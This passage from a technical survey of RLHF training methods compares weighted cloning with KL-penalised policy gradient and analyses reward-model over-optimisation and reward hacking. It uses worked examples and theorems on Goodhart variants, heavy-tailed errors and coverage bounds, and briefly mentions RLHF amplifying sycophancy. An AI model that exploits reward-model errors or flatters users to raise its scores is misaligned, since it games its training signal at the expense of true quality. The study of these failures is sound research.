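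A policy can also collapse because the target itself is narrow. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the target makes the higher-reward one about 10^43 times as likely. Perfect optimisation in either direction would then produce a single answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove.

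Although weighted cloning has a mode-covering objective, in practice it covers only the peaks that appear in its samples from the reference policy. It relies on those samples because samples from π* are not available, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes.

Dymetman computed a small case exactly. The responses were sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the reward was 1 if the first and last tokens matched and 0 otherwise. The policy's choice of last token could depend only on the middle one, so the policy could not represent the target. At β = 0.2, optimising the penalised objective put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on a single sequence.

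When the same policy class was instead fitted to the original model's valid responses using the cloning divergence, its responses stayed far more varied, but only about 39% were valid, barely more than the original model's 35%. A restricted policy that covers all the valid responses can also produce many invalid ones.

Dymetman then removed the restriction, so that the policy could represent the target. When trained by gradient ascent from the original model, the policy still collapsed at low β, because the steep early gains in validity led it towards a single answer. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The training path caused the collapse in this case, since neither the policy class nor the target required it.

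### The direction of the penalty

The direction of the KL penalty towards the reference policy is a separate choice from the one between policy gradient and weighted cloning, though the literature often conflates them. Replacing KL(π‖π_ref) with KL(π_ref‖π) in the objective changes the target but does not turn policy gradient into cloning. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the new target is proportional to π_ref(y) / (Λ − r̂(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. KL(π_ref‖π) does little to stop a rare response from becoming much more likely. In the example at β = 1, the new target gives D a probability of 76%, compared with 35% under the usual penalty.

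GRPO often makes this substitution implicitly. Zhang and Ba explain that its usual estimator gives the correct average value of KL(π‖π_ref), but differentiating it gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). A training log would therefore report the first divergence while training penalised the second. They also distinguish a penalty on the whole response, which counts all later divergence against each token, from GRPO's penalty on each token separately. They recommend the per-token penalty for long reasoning, although the whole-response penalty gives the exact gradient of the stated objective.

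Experiments on the direction of the KL penalty have produced different results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better results in mathematics with KL(π‖π_ref). *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tested both directions of a penalty towards the policy that supplied the samples, and found that the mode-covering direction trained more steadily but finished lower. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the mode-covering direction clearly better when the penalty was measured from an adjusted copy of the current policy. These results do not necessarily conflict, because each paper measured the penalty from a different policy. None of the three compares policy gradient with cloning.

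### Where the two methods stand if training stops early

Starting from the reference policy at β = 1, ten exact steps of size 1 on each objective give the following shares:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Penalised policy gradient, ten steps | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.22 |
| Weighted cloning, ten steps | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
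| Target π* | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

Cloning approaches the target much faster, which is a disadvantage here because the target is bad. Policy gradient is slow to raise rare responses, whether they are excellent or the reward model overrates them. If D deserved its score, cloning would be well ahead. These figures are exact averages over all responses, but with 16 samples per step, either method would usually miss D at the start.

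### Whether negative weights are the essential difference

An obvious difference is that policy gradient gives below-average responses negative weights, while cloning weights are never negative. To compare them fairly, both gradients need to be averages over the current policy's samples. The cloning gradient, divided by Z, becomes

E_π[(π*/π) ∇log π]

and the penalised policy gradient becomes

β E_π[log(π*/π) ∇log π]

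Both methods therefore weight a response according to how far its target probability exceeds its current probability. Cloning uses the ratio of target to current probability, and policy gradient uses the logarithm of that ratio. The 1/π weight in ordinary fine-tuning is the same ratio with a single demonstration as the target. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) also derives this weight.

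Either expression can take a baseline without changing its expected value. The average of π*/π over the policy's samples is 1, so 1 is the natural baseline for cloning. At the reference policy with β = 1, the weights after subtracting the baselines are:

| Response | Policy gradient weight | Effect on logit | Cloning weight | Effect on logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.73 | −0.365 | −0.76 | −0.381 |
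| B | +0.27 | +0.081 | −0.35 | −0.106 |
| C | +1.27 | +0.241 | +0.76 | +0.144 |
| D | +4.27 | +0.043 | +34.3 | +0.343 |

The cloning weights for A and B are now negative, but the expected step is the same as with the original positive weights. So negative weights cannot be the essential difference between cloning and policy gradient when the samples come from the current policy. The first cloning step is itself a policy gradient step, on the reward exp(r̂/β) instead of r̂. Conversely, Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) proved in *An operator view of policy gradient methods* that, for any positive rewards, a REINFORCE step is the first gradient step towards imitating the current policy's samples weighted by reward.

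For large β the exponential is almost linear, so the first steps of the two methods nearly coincide. At β = 10 the cloning step, multiplied by 10, is −0.37, +0.07, +0.25 and +0.05. Later steps differ because policy gradient draws new samples and recomputes its weights, while cloning keeps imitating the old, weighted sample. Ghosh and colleagues warn that fitting a restricted policy to a better target can cancel the improvement.

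With finite samples, negative weights are useful even on-policy. If all the weights are positive, every sampled response lowers the logits of the responses that happened not to appear. A batch without response D therefore makes D less likely, whatever its score. If the weights in the batch add up to zero, the net change to an unsampled response's logit is zero, and the update stays closer to what the data support.

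### Negative weights on old data

Sign becomes crucial once developers reuse samples without correcting for the policy's movement. Suppose they keep responses from the reference policy and subtract the baseline of 0.73 from the scores. Training then maximises

Σ π_ref(y) (r̂(y) − 0.73) log π(y)

The gradient on the four logits is −0.365, +0.081, +0.241 and +0.043 at every step, because it does not depend on the current policy. A's logit falls forever and C ends up with all the probability, a runaway that cloning's non-negative weights prevent.

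With a baseline of 0, all the weights are non-negative and training settles at 41% B, 52% C and 7% D. The baseline has no effect on the expected on-policy gradient, but here it determines where training ends. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* proves that a positive baseline adds a push away from the policy that produced the data, and a negative one adds a pull towards it.

On-policy training avoids the runaway because the policy seldom samples a response that it has made rare, whereas old data still contain that response at its original frequency. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its original probability would restore the correct gradient, but these ratios vary enormously over long texts. They also shrink the update for a good response that the policy rarely gives, so that response takes a long time to become common.

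The tapered method keeps the full weight on good responses, as in cloning, but multiplies the negative weight on a bad response by the probability ratio, capped at 1. If the old policy gave a bad response 10% of the time and the current one gives it 0.1% of the time, the response keeps only 1% of its negative weight. The paper proves that this tapering gives the objective an upper bound without a KL penalty.

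Its main experiment trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, on a fixed set of the model's own solutions to school mathematics problems, with 16 solutions per problem. Correct answers received a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first, then collapsed and produced mostly unusable output. PPO made little progress because most samples soon fell outside its clipping range. The tapered method kept improving and clearly beat training on the correct solutions alone. It did best when correct solutions carried about 10–20% of the effective weight.

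Standard ratio weighting performed equally well in the default configuration, where a limit on gradient size kept it stable. With that limit relaxed and 60% of the data incorrect, 31% of its solutions were bad after training, up from 12% before. The taper therefore seems to improve robustness more than peak performance. The answers were also checkable, so a negative weight nearly always marked a real mistake. With a learned reward model, some good responses would get negative weights because the model scores them too low.

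### Where each method queries the reward model

In offline cloning, the reward model scores a fixed set of responses. These usually come from the reference policy, so they are close to the reward model's training data. Once the weights are computed, the reward model has no further influence.

Policy gradient scores new responses from the current policy at every step. With the batch size and number of steps used by Jha and colleagues, a run scores 512 responses per step, or 46,080 over 90 steps. (They checked mathematical answers instead of using a learned reward model.) As the policy changes, the scored responses shift towards ones that the human comparisons covered thinly or missed. The chance that 16 samples contain D is 15% at the start and 81% once D's share reaches 10%, and each time D appears, another update favours it.

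New scores can also correct the policy. If training on C accidentally makes some unsampled response more likely, policy gradient will soon sample that response, and a low score will make it less likely again. Offline cloning can't make this correction because it doesn't score new responses. Repeated cloning lies between the two, because it scores new responses only at the start of each round.

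## Why optimising a proxy can lower the true reward

Weighted cloning and penalised policy gradient have the same optimum, π*, which depends only on the reference policy, the proxy reward and the temperature. Whether π* achieves high true reward depends on where the reward model makes mistakes. Theorists have studied this under different assumptions, and some of the best-known results explain why improvement slows but not why true reward would fall.

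### Lowering the temperature in the four-response example

In the four-response example, π* is easy to compute at any temperature:

| β | Share of C | Share of D | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 1.31 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 1.19 | 2.63 | −0.20 |
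| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 4.18 | 4.82 | −2.73 |

True reward peaks near β = 2.9, when D's share is still only 4%. Below about β = 1.7, true reward is lower than under the reference policy.

The β that a developer sets can be misleading if training repeats, because six rounds of unanchored cloning at β = 3 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. The first round raises true reward to 0.75, which would look like a success in a test. The second lowers it to 0.57, below its starting point, and the sixth leaves it at −2.73.

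*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula for changes of this kind. For any property g of a response, such as its true reward, its length or how far it flatters the user, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that

E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r̂/β)) / Z

This follows from the formula for π*, since E_π*[g] is E_ref[g exp(r̂/β)] / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r̂/β). True reward therefore improves if it has a positive covariance with the exponential of the score in the reference policy's output. At a high temperature the exponential is almost linear, so a positive correlation with the score itself is enough. In the example that correlation is 0.58, and true reward improves at first. At β = 1, D's exponential weight is so large that D dominates the covariance despite being rare, and true reward falls by 0.85.

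*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this pattern to define reward hacking. Hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with true reward under the base policy, but optimising it leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. By that definition, hacking in the example starts at β = 1.7, while over-optimisation starts at β = 2.9.

A reward model can overrate a bad response without causing a decline. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities at every temperature, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves, because the exponential factors cancel. If the reward model gave D a score of 2, the same as C, there would always be 19 Cs for every D, and true reward would climb steadily towards 1.75. The decline happens because D scores higher than C. (The result applies to exact optimisation. In a real network, updates on one prompt affect others, which can either suppress or amplify hacking.)

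### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later wrote the familiar version about measures and targets, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

The law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

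- **Regressional.** Selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. The response with the highest score is probably good, but it probably also got a lucky score.
- **Extremal.** Extreme values of the measure come from unusual cases, where its relationship with the goal is different. Either the measure was too simple all along, or the relationship itself changes. For example, wind speed follows one pattern with height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer.
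- **Causal.** Acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises them without teaching anyone anything. Similarly, thorough answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality in human comparisons, but padding a poor answer doesn't improve it.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different goals exploits the measure. The standard example is a story, possibly apocryphal, about colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

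These variants often occur together. Padding is a causal problem at ordinary lengths and becomes an extremal one when answers grow longer than any in the reward model's training data. Response D is an extremal case. The mathematics below does not require the policy to have goals of its own, so it does not involve the adversarial variant.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the regressional variant the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for noise of a known size. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the proxy and the true reward can change sharply at a point nobody has observed.

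### Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it never lowers the true reward, even if the proxy is imperfect. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. It proves that if every stochastic policy is available, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. For a single prompt, this follows because both expected rewards are linear in the policy's probabilities. If neither reward is constant across responses, and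 they differ by more than a positive scale factor and an added constant, some small shift of probability between responses raises expected proxy reward and lowers expected true reward.

Even a proxy that ranks every individual response correctly can fail this test. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2.1. A policy that always gives B earns 1 on both measures. A policy that gives C 49% of the time and A otherwise averages a higher proxy reward, 1.03, but a lower true reward, 0.98. The loss is only 0.02, though, and the policy with the highest proxy reward always gives C, which also has the highest true reward.

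The definition is therefore very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Useful unhackable proxies become possible if the policies are restricted to a finite set, but not if they are restricted to those that are nearly optimal for the proxy or nearly deterministic. They give the example of a robot that either cleans or ignores each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it can never gain proxy reward by cleaning fewer rooms. If it were rewarded only for the attic, it would earn more by cleaning just that room than by cleaning the other two. The possible policies of a language model form a continuum of probability distributions, so the negative result is the relevant one.

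A hackable proxy can still be useful if optimisation is limited. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a model where developers can convey only a limited number of bits about what they want. It proves that unless this number is astronomically large, a sufficiently capable optimiser of the proxy causes a catastrophe. But it also proves that for any positive number of bits, some proxy improves on the status quo when a strong enough KL penalty restrains the optimiser. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The law establishes that a useful amount of optimisation exists but doesn't give developers a way to find it.

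### Noise that is independent of quality

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy adds random noise to the true reward. Let the true reward X and the error Z be independent and normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, with r̂ = X + Z. For jointly normal variables, the average of X at a given score is a straight line in the score, with slope

Cov(X, X + Z) / Var(X + Z) = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

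Best-of-n, filtering and π* all change a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. They leave the distribution of true quality at each score as it was, so

true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

When true reward and noise have equal variances, half of any increase in the proxy is an increase in true reward. If both variances are 1, best-of-1,000 sampling raises the proxy by 4.6 and true reward by 2.3, whereas choosing by true reward would raise it by 3.2. Noise makes optimisation less efficient, but every increase in the proxy still brings an increase in true reward. Gao and colleagues derived the formula and concluded that noise of this kind could not explain the declines in their own experiment.

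For π*, independence alone gives a stronger result, even if the noise is not normal. The weight exp((X + Z)/β) is the product of exp(X/β) and exp(Z/β). Because X and Z are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of X, provided only that the average of exp(Z/β) is finite. True quality therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had used the true reward at the same β. The noise increases the KL divergence but does not reduce true reward, which never falls as β decreases.

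With best-of-n, expected true reward can fall as n grows. Suppose that true reward is normal with variance 1 and that the proxy mistakenly adds 10 points to one response in 1,000, regardless of quality. The expected true reward of the chosen response is 2.27 at n = 100 but only 0.89 at n = 3,000, because about three responses have the bonus and the chosen one is almost always among them. It then rises to 1.50 at n = 10,000 and 2.50 at n = 100,000, as best-of-n chooses among many responses with the bonus. With exact π* on the same proxy, expected true reward is 1/β, which rises steadily as β falls.

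*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, under very general conditions, true reward either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or has exactly one turning point, the "hacking threshold". In this example, true reward rises, falls and rises again, so the claim requires some restriction on the errors. A single peak is still a good description of many cases, including the four-response example.

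### Heavy-tailed errors

The cancellation for π* fails if extreme errors are too common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If Z is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(Z/β) is infinite at every temperature, so the penalised objective has no optimum.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives no protection when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. They construct one by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of scores above t to c/t, for a constant c.

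For example, suppose the probability of a proxy score above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1. Responses that score above 1,000 are then one in a million, and their average score is 2,000. Raising their probability to 1% adds about 20 to the expected proxy reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original policy. With a threshold of one million, raising the probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ also adds about 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. The policy behaves as before in all but one of every 100,000 responses. If the true reward is light-tailed, its expected value can barely change at such a small divergence, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error.

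This doesn't work with a light tail. If the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% increases the expected score by about 10 and the divergence by about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that a light-tailed reward has a limited expected value at any fixed divergence, and that the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

The heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that bad policies exist but not that training will find them. Policy gradient trains on the policy's own samples, which would rarely include a response with a probability of 10⁻¹². Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow during training. They consider the danger greater when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues sometimes did, because the policy can then gain proxy reward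 by making its rare exploits more extreme while lowering quality elsewhere.

They also analysed a simpler form of optimisation, which accepts only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavy compared with that of quality, average true reward eventually falls back to the reference average as the threshold rises. This happens because high scores then come almost entirely from huge errors, which carry no information about quality. If the error's tail is light enough and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

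*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that, in the same additive model, normal errors cause only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Errors with a power-law tail heavier than the goal's can make the goal and the measure negatively correlated among the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises such results as three regimes: *benign*, where optimisation stays useful; *weak*, where it becomes useless; and *strong*, where it does harm. The regime gets worse as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

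Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were close to normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normally distributed, while the larger model's results were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Using it 1% of the time would raise the expected score by only about 0.02, and would add 13 nats of KL divergence because the sequence is so improbable.

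This is reassuring about those two models, although a search can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. A limit on the score rules out infinite rewards but doesn't prevent over-optimisation, which happens in the four-response example even though no score exceeds 5.

Changing the penalty can also help with heavy-tailed rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence of an order above 1, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. For a broad class of tails, the proxy reward then has an upper limit at any fixed divergence, but an increase in the proxy reward may still not reflect an increase in the true reward.

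### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models are light-tailed, and KL penalties work well when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, something else must explain the declines in true reward that researchers observe. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of quality. The features that earn an undeserved score, such as confidently stated made-up facts, may also make a response worse. The four-response example has this dependence, since the reward model's only mistake is on the worst response.

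The size of a reward model's error can depend on a response's quality even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normal with variance 1. The proxy equals the true reward except for mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of the average, where it adds normal noise with variance 4. Among responses that score above 1, the average true reward is 0.74. Among those that score above 4, it is 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses that received large positive noise. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs slowly towards 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better mediocre responses need less noise to pass, so selection favours them.) An unbiased, light-tailed reward model can therefore produce over-optimisation.

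### A low average error is not enough

A reward model's average accuracy on the reference policy's output gives little weight to rare responses, while optimisation may give them a great deal.

Suppose D were ten thousand times rarer, with a probability of one in a million. The reward model's root-mean-square error over the reference policy's output would fall from 0.8 to 0.008, but at β = 0.25, D would still make up 45% of the optimal policy's responses. Better accuracy lowers the temperature at which the damage starts, but any non-zero error of this type will cause it at a low enough temperature.

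*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) analyses this trade-off for a two-layer neural network that learns a reward depending on a single hidden direction in its input. The paper measures success by the policy's true reward rather than by prediction error. Lowering the temperature brings the policy closer to the best responses but amplifies the network's errors exponentially, so only a certain range of temperatures gives good results. The range shrinks if an imperfect proxy also supplies the weights for fitting the reward model.

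Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how far a policy departs from the reference by the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E_π[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

This is the average factor by which the policy has raised the probability of its own responses. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|r̂ − r| ≤ ε √C(π)

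where r is the true reward. In the example at β = 1, C is 13.2, so the bound is 2.91. The actual average error is 2.82, so the bound is nearly exact.

The coverage coefficient also shows why KL divergence alone can mislead. In the example, best-of-7 and π* both have a KL divergence of 0.98 nats, but the true reward is 1.44 for best-of-7 and almost exactly zero for π*. π* has the higher proxy reward, 2.41 against 1.99, because by definition it gets the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence. It does so here by giving D 30% of the time. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it is unaffected by how far the proxy mistakenly scores D above the others. The coverage coefficient is 3.3 for best-of-7 and 9.8 for π*.

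Best-of-n can raise a response's probability by a factor of n at most, so C is at most n. Huang and colleagues used this to bound how far it falls short of a good comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that rewards lie in a fixed range, the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε √n

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response, but the second term grows because there are more opportunities for error. They proved that for every large n, there are cases where best-of-n does lose about ε√n. With the best choice of n, the shortfall is about (Cε²)^(1/3).

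No method that relies on samples and scores can guarantee a shortfall much below √(Cε²). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.04, while the best-of-n guarantee is 0.12. Best-of-n can close this gap when no single response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference policy. It can't do so in general, because n controls both the size of the search and the strength of optimisation.

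### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues proposed a method that does reach the lower limit, up to a constant factor. It replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty, which is half of C(π) − 1 and therefore penalises poor coverage directly. The optimal policy becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now grows linearly with its score and not exponentially. Huang and colleagues describe this as pessimism, because the penalty is greatest for rare responses, where the reward model has the least evidence.

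The effect is large in this example. The highest true reward at any β is 1.25 for the χ² policy, compared with 0.75 for the KL policy. When both policies have a proxy reward of 1.5, the true reward is 1.08 for the χ² policy and 0.64 for the KL policy. But a weak χ² penalty also fails. At β = 0.1, D's share is 34% and the true reward is 0.33.

The method needs no training. It draws n responses, uses them to estimate λ, and accepts or rejects responses at random so that the accepted ones follow the formula. Beyond a certain n, extra samples make the approximation more accurate but don't strengthen the optimisation, so the performance guarantee doesn't deteriorate. Sampling from the KL-penalised optimum this way could require exponentially more samples as β falls. Huang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that this optimum can miss the lower limit whatever the value of β.

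They tested the pessimistic method on questions with checkable answers. On school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the policy and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic method because they tuned its β but fixed n for best-of-n. The pessimistic method seems to help mainly when the reward model is poor.

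### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Huang and colleagues take the reward model's error as given. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead ask how much true reward a developer can achieve with a given number of human comparisons, regardless of the reward model they fit.

Their model has a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns μ on average. If the trained policy's expected KL divergence is at most K, then

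gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum.

**The divergence limit.** No policy can score more than β log Z in a penalised objective. This holds for any reward, so it holds for the true reward minus μ. The average of exp((r − μ)/β) for a normal distribution is exp(σ²/(2β²)), which gives

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K).

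**The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data reveal nothing about the others, whose expected reward remains μ. The expected gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of G, where G is the largest of zero and the values of r − μ among the suitable responses that appear in the comparisons. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, and on average at most 2pM of these responses are suitable, so

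E[exp(G/β)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(σ²/(2β²))

By Jensen's inequality, E[G]/β is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Hence

gain ≤ β log(1 + 2pM) + σ²/(2β)

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data limit is 3.6σ, and a KL budget above 6.4 nats can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.2σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM). They report that the predicted dependence on M fits experiments with a simulated judge.

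They also proved that a suitable set of comparisons, reference policy and proxy can come within a constant factor of the limit. Their proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, called the *posterior mean*. With this proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected true reward for any policy that relies only on the comparisons and the prompt. Raising one raises the other by the same amount, so a larger KL budget can never lower expected true reward.

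The theorem therefore explains a plateau and not a decline. It shows that beyond a certain point the data can't support further gains. To explain why true reward would then fall, a theory also has to say how the reward model departs from the posterior mean. (The equality is an average over all the true rewards consistent with the data, so an individual run could still be unlucky.)

*Embedded Agency* recommends the posterior mean as the Bayesian remedy for noise. Suppose one response scores 5 points above average, but the noise in its score has nine times the variance of true quality. The formula for normal noise reduces its expected advantage to 0.5 points. Another response scores only 2 points above average, but its noise variance is one-third that of true quality, so its expected advantage is 1.5 points. The correction reverses their order because the first score is much noisier. An ordinary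 reward model outputs a single score without this adjustment, so it still ranks the first response higher.

### Which results depend on the training method

Some of these results, including the coverage inequality and the upper bound of Aouad and colleagues, apply to a finished policy however the developer trained it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) adds an exact formula for the shortfall from using a proxy. If the developer's aim is true reward minus the KL penalty, any policy π falls short of the best possible score by β KL(π‖π*_true), where π*_true is the optimum for the true reward. In the example at β = 1, the best possible score is 1.00. The policy that perfectly optimises the proxy scores −1.39, far below the reference policy's 0.65.

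Skalse and colleagues' theorem concerns pairs of policies and assumes nothing about how training moves between them, so it can't show whether a particular method will ever move from the better policy to the worse one. The heavy-tail theorem has the same limitation.

The temperature sweep, the covariance formula and the result on independent noise all assume that the policy has reached π*. Weighted cloning and penalised policy gradient share that optimum, so these results apply equally to both. The two methods differ before they reach it, in speed and in the responses they sample. Huang and colleagues' bound applies only to best-of-n, although the limit on C also holds for a policy that imitates best-of-n output exactly. None of these theorems shows which of the two training methods will over-optimise more in practice.

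## Experiments that compare the two methods directly

An ideal comparison would give both methods the same starting policy, the same learned reward and the same number of samples, and change only the update. Most published comparisons also change something else, such as how often the policy draws new samples or how the method calculates log-probabilities. Policy gradient methods have done better in most of these comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin, but these other differences make it hard to say why.

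### Robot control with a shared value function

Developers of robot policies often have a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more during training, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. They usually begin by fitting a value function, Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Like a reward model, Q is an imperfect learned proxy. They then derive a policy from Q.

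Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared three ways of training a policy from a learned value function, Q. They finished training each value function before training any policy from it, so all three methods could work from the same Q. Their 15,488 runs covered eight simulated environments, including walking robots, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot arm in a kitchen. They fitted Q in two ways in each environment, which made 16 settings.

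One method was advantage-weighted regression, with weights exp(A/β). Another was a behaviour-constrained policy gradient, which maximises the average of

Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a|s)

where μ(s) is the policy's average action in state s and a is the recorded action. The log-probability term is ordinary cloning, and α sets its strength. The remaining method was best-of-n sampling from a policy that clones the recordings, with Q choosing among the n actions.

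These are half of the settings, and each score is an average over many combinations of data sizes. IQL, SARSA and CRL are ways of fitting Q.

| Environment and value function | Advantage-weighted regression | Policy gradient | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
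| Large maze with goals, CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Camera-based manipulation, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The policy gradient scored higher than advantage-weighted regression in 13 of the 16 settings. In one maze setting every method scored zero, and on the hopper the policy gradient scored one point lower. Its only clear loss was on camera-based manipulation with IQL.

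On the walker with exploratory data, replacing IQL with SARSA changed either method's score by at most 5 points, while replacing advantage-weighted regression with the policy gradient added more than 90. Researchers had put more effort into improving value functions than into using them better, and this result suggests that the balance was wrong. The large maze without goals was an exception, where every method failed with SARSA.

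### Three explanations for the gap

Park and colleagues offer three reasons for the policy gradient's advantage. The first is that the policy gradient can choose actions outside the range of the recordings. Suppose the recordings for some state contain the actions 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and that Q(s, a) = a, so larger actions always have higher values. If the policy is a bell curve, weighted cloning centres it on a weighted average of the recorded actions, which can't exceed 0.4 however low β is. If the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the policy gradient centres it on 0.2 + 1/α, which is 0.7 at α = 2.

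This extrapolation helps only if Q is still accurate at 0.7. If the true value peaks at 0.5 and then falls as steeply as it rose, the action 0.7 is worth only 0.3, whereas weighted cloning at a low β would have earned nearly 0.4. Because a policy gradient is free to extrapolate, it can make better use of a good value function than weighted cloning can, but it can also exploit the errors in a bad one.

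The second reason is that weighted cloning has a small effective sample size. With the smallest maze dataset and β = 1/3, comparing training and validation losses showed severe overfitting.

Third, the weights are never negative, so a flexible network that sees each state only once may memorise every recorded action, good or bad, as Kozakowski and colleagues proved.

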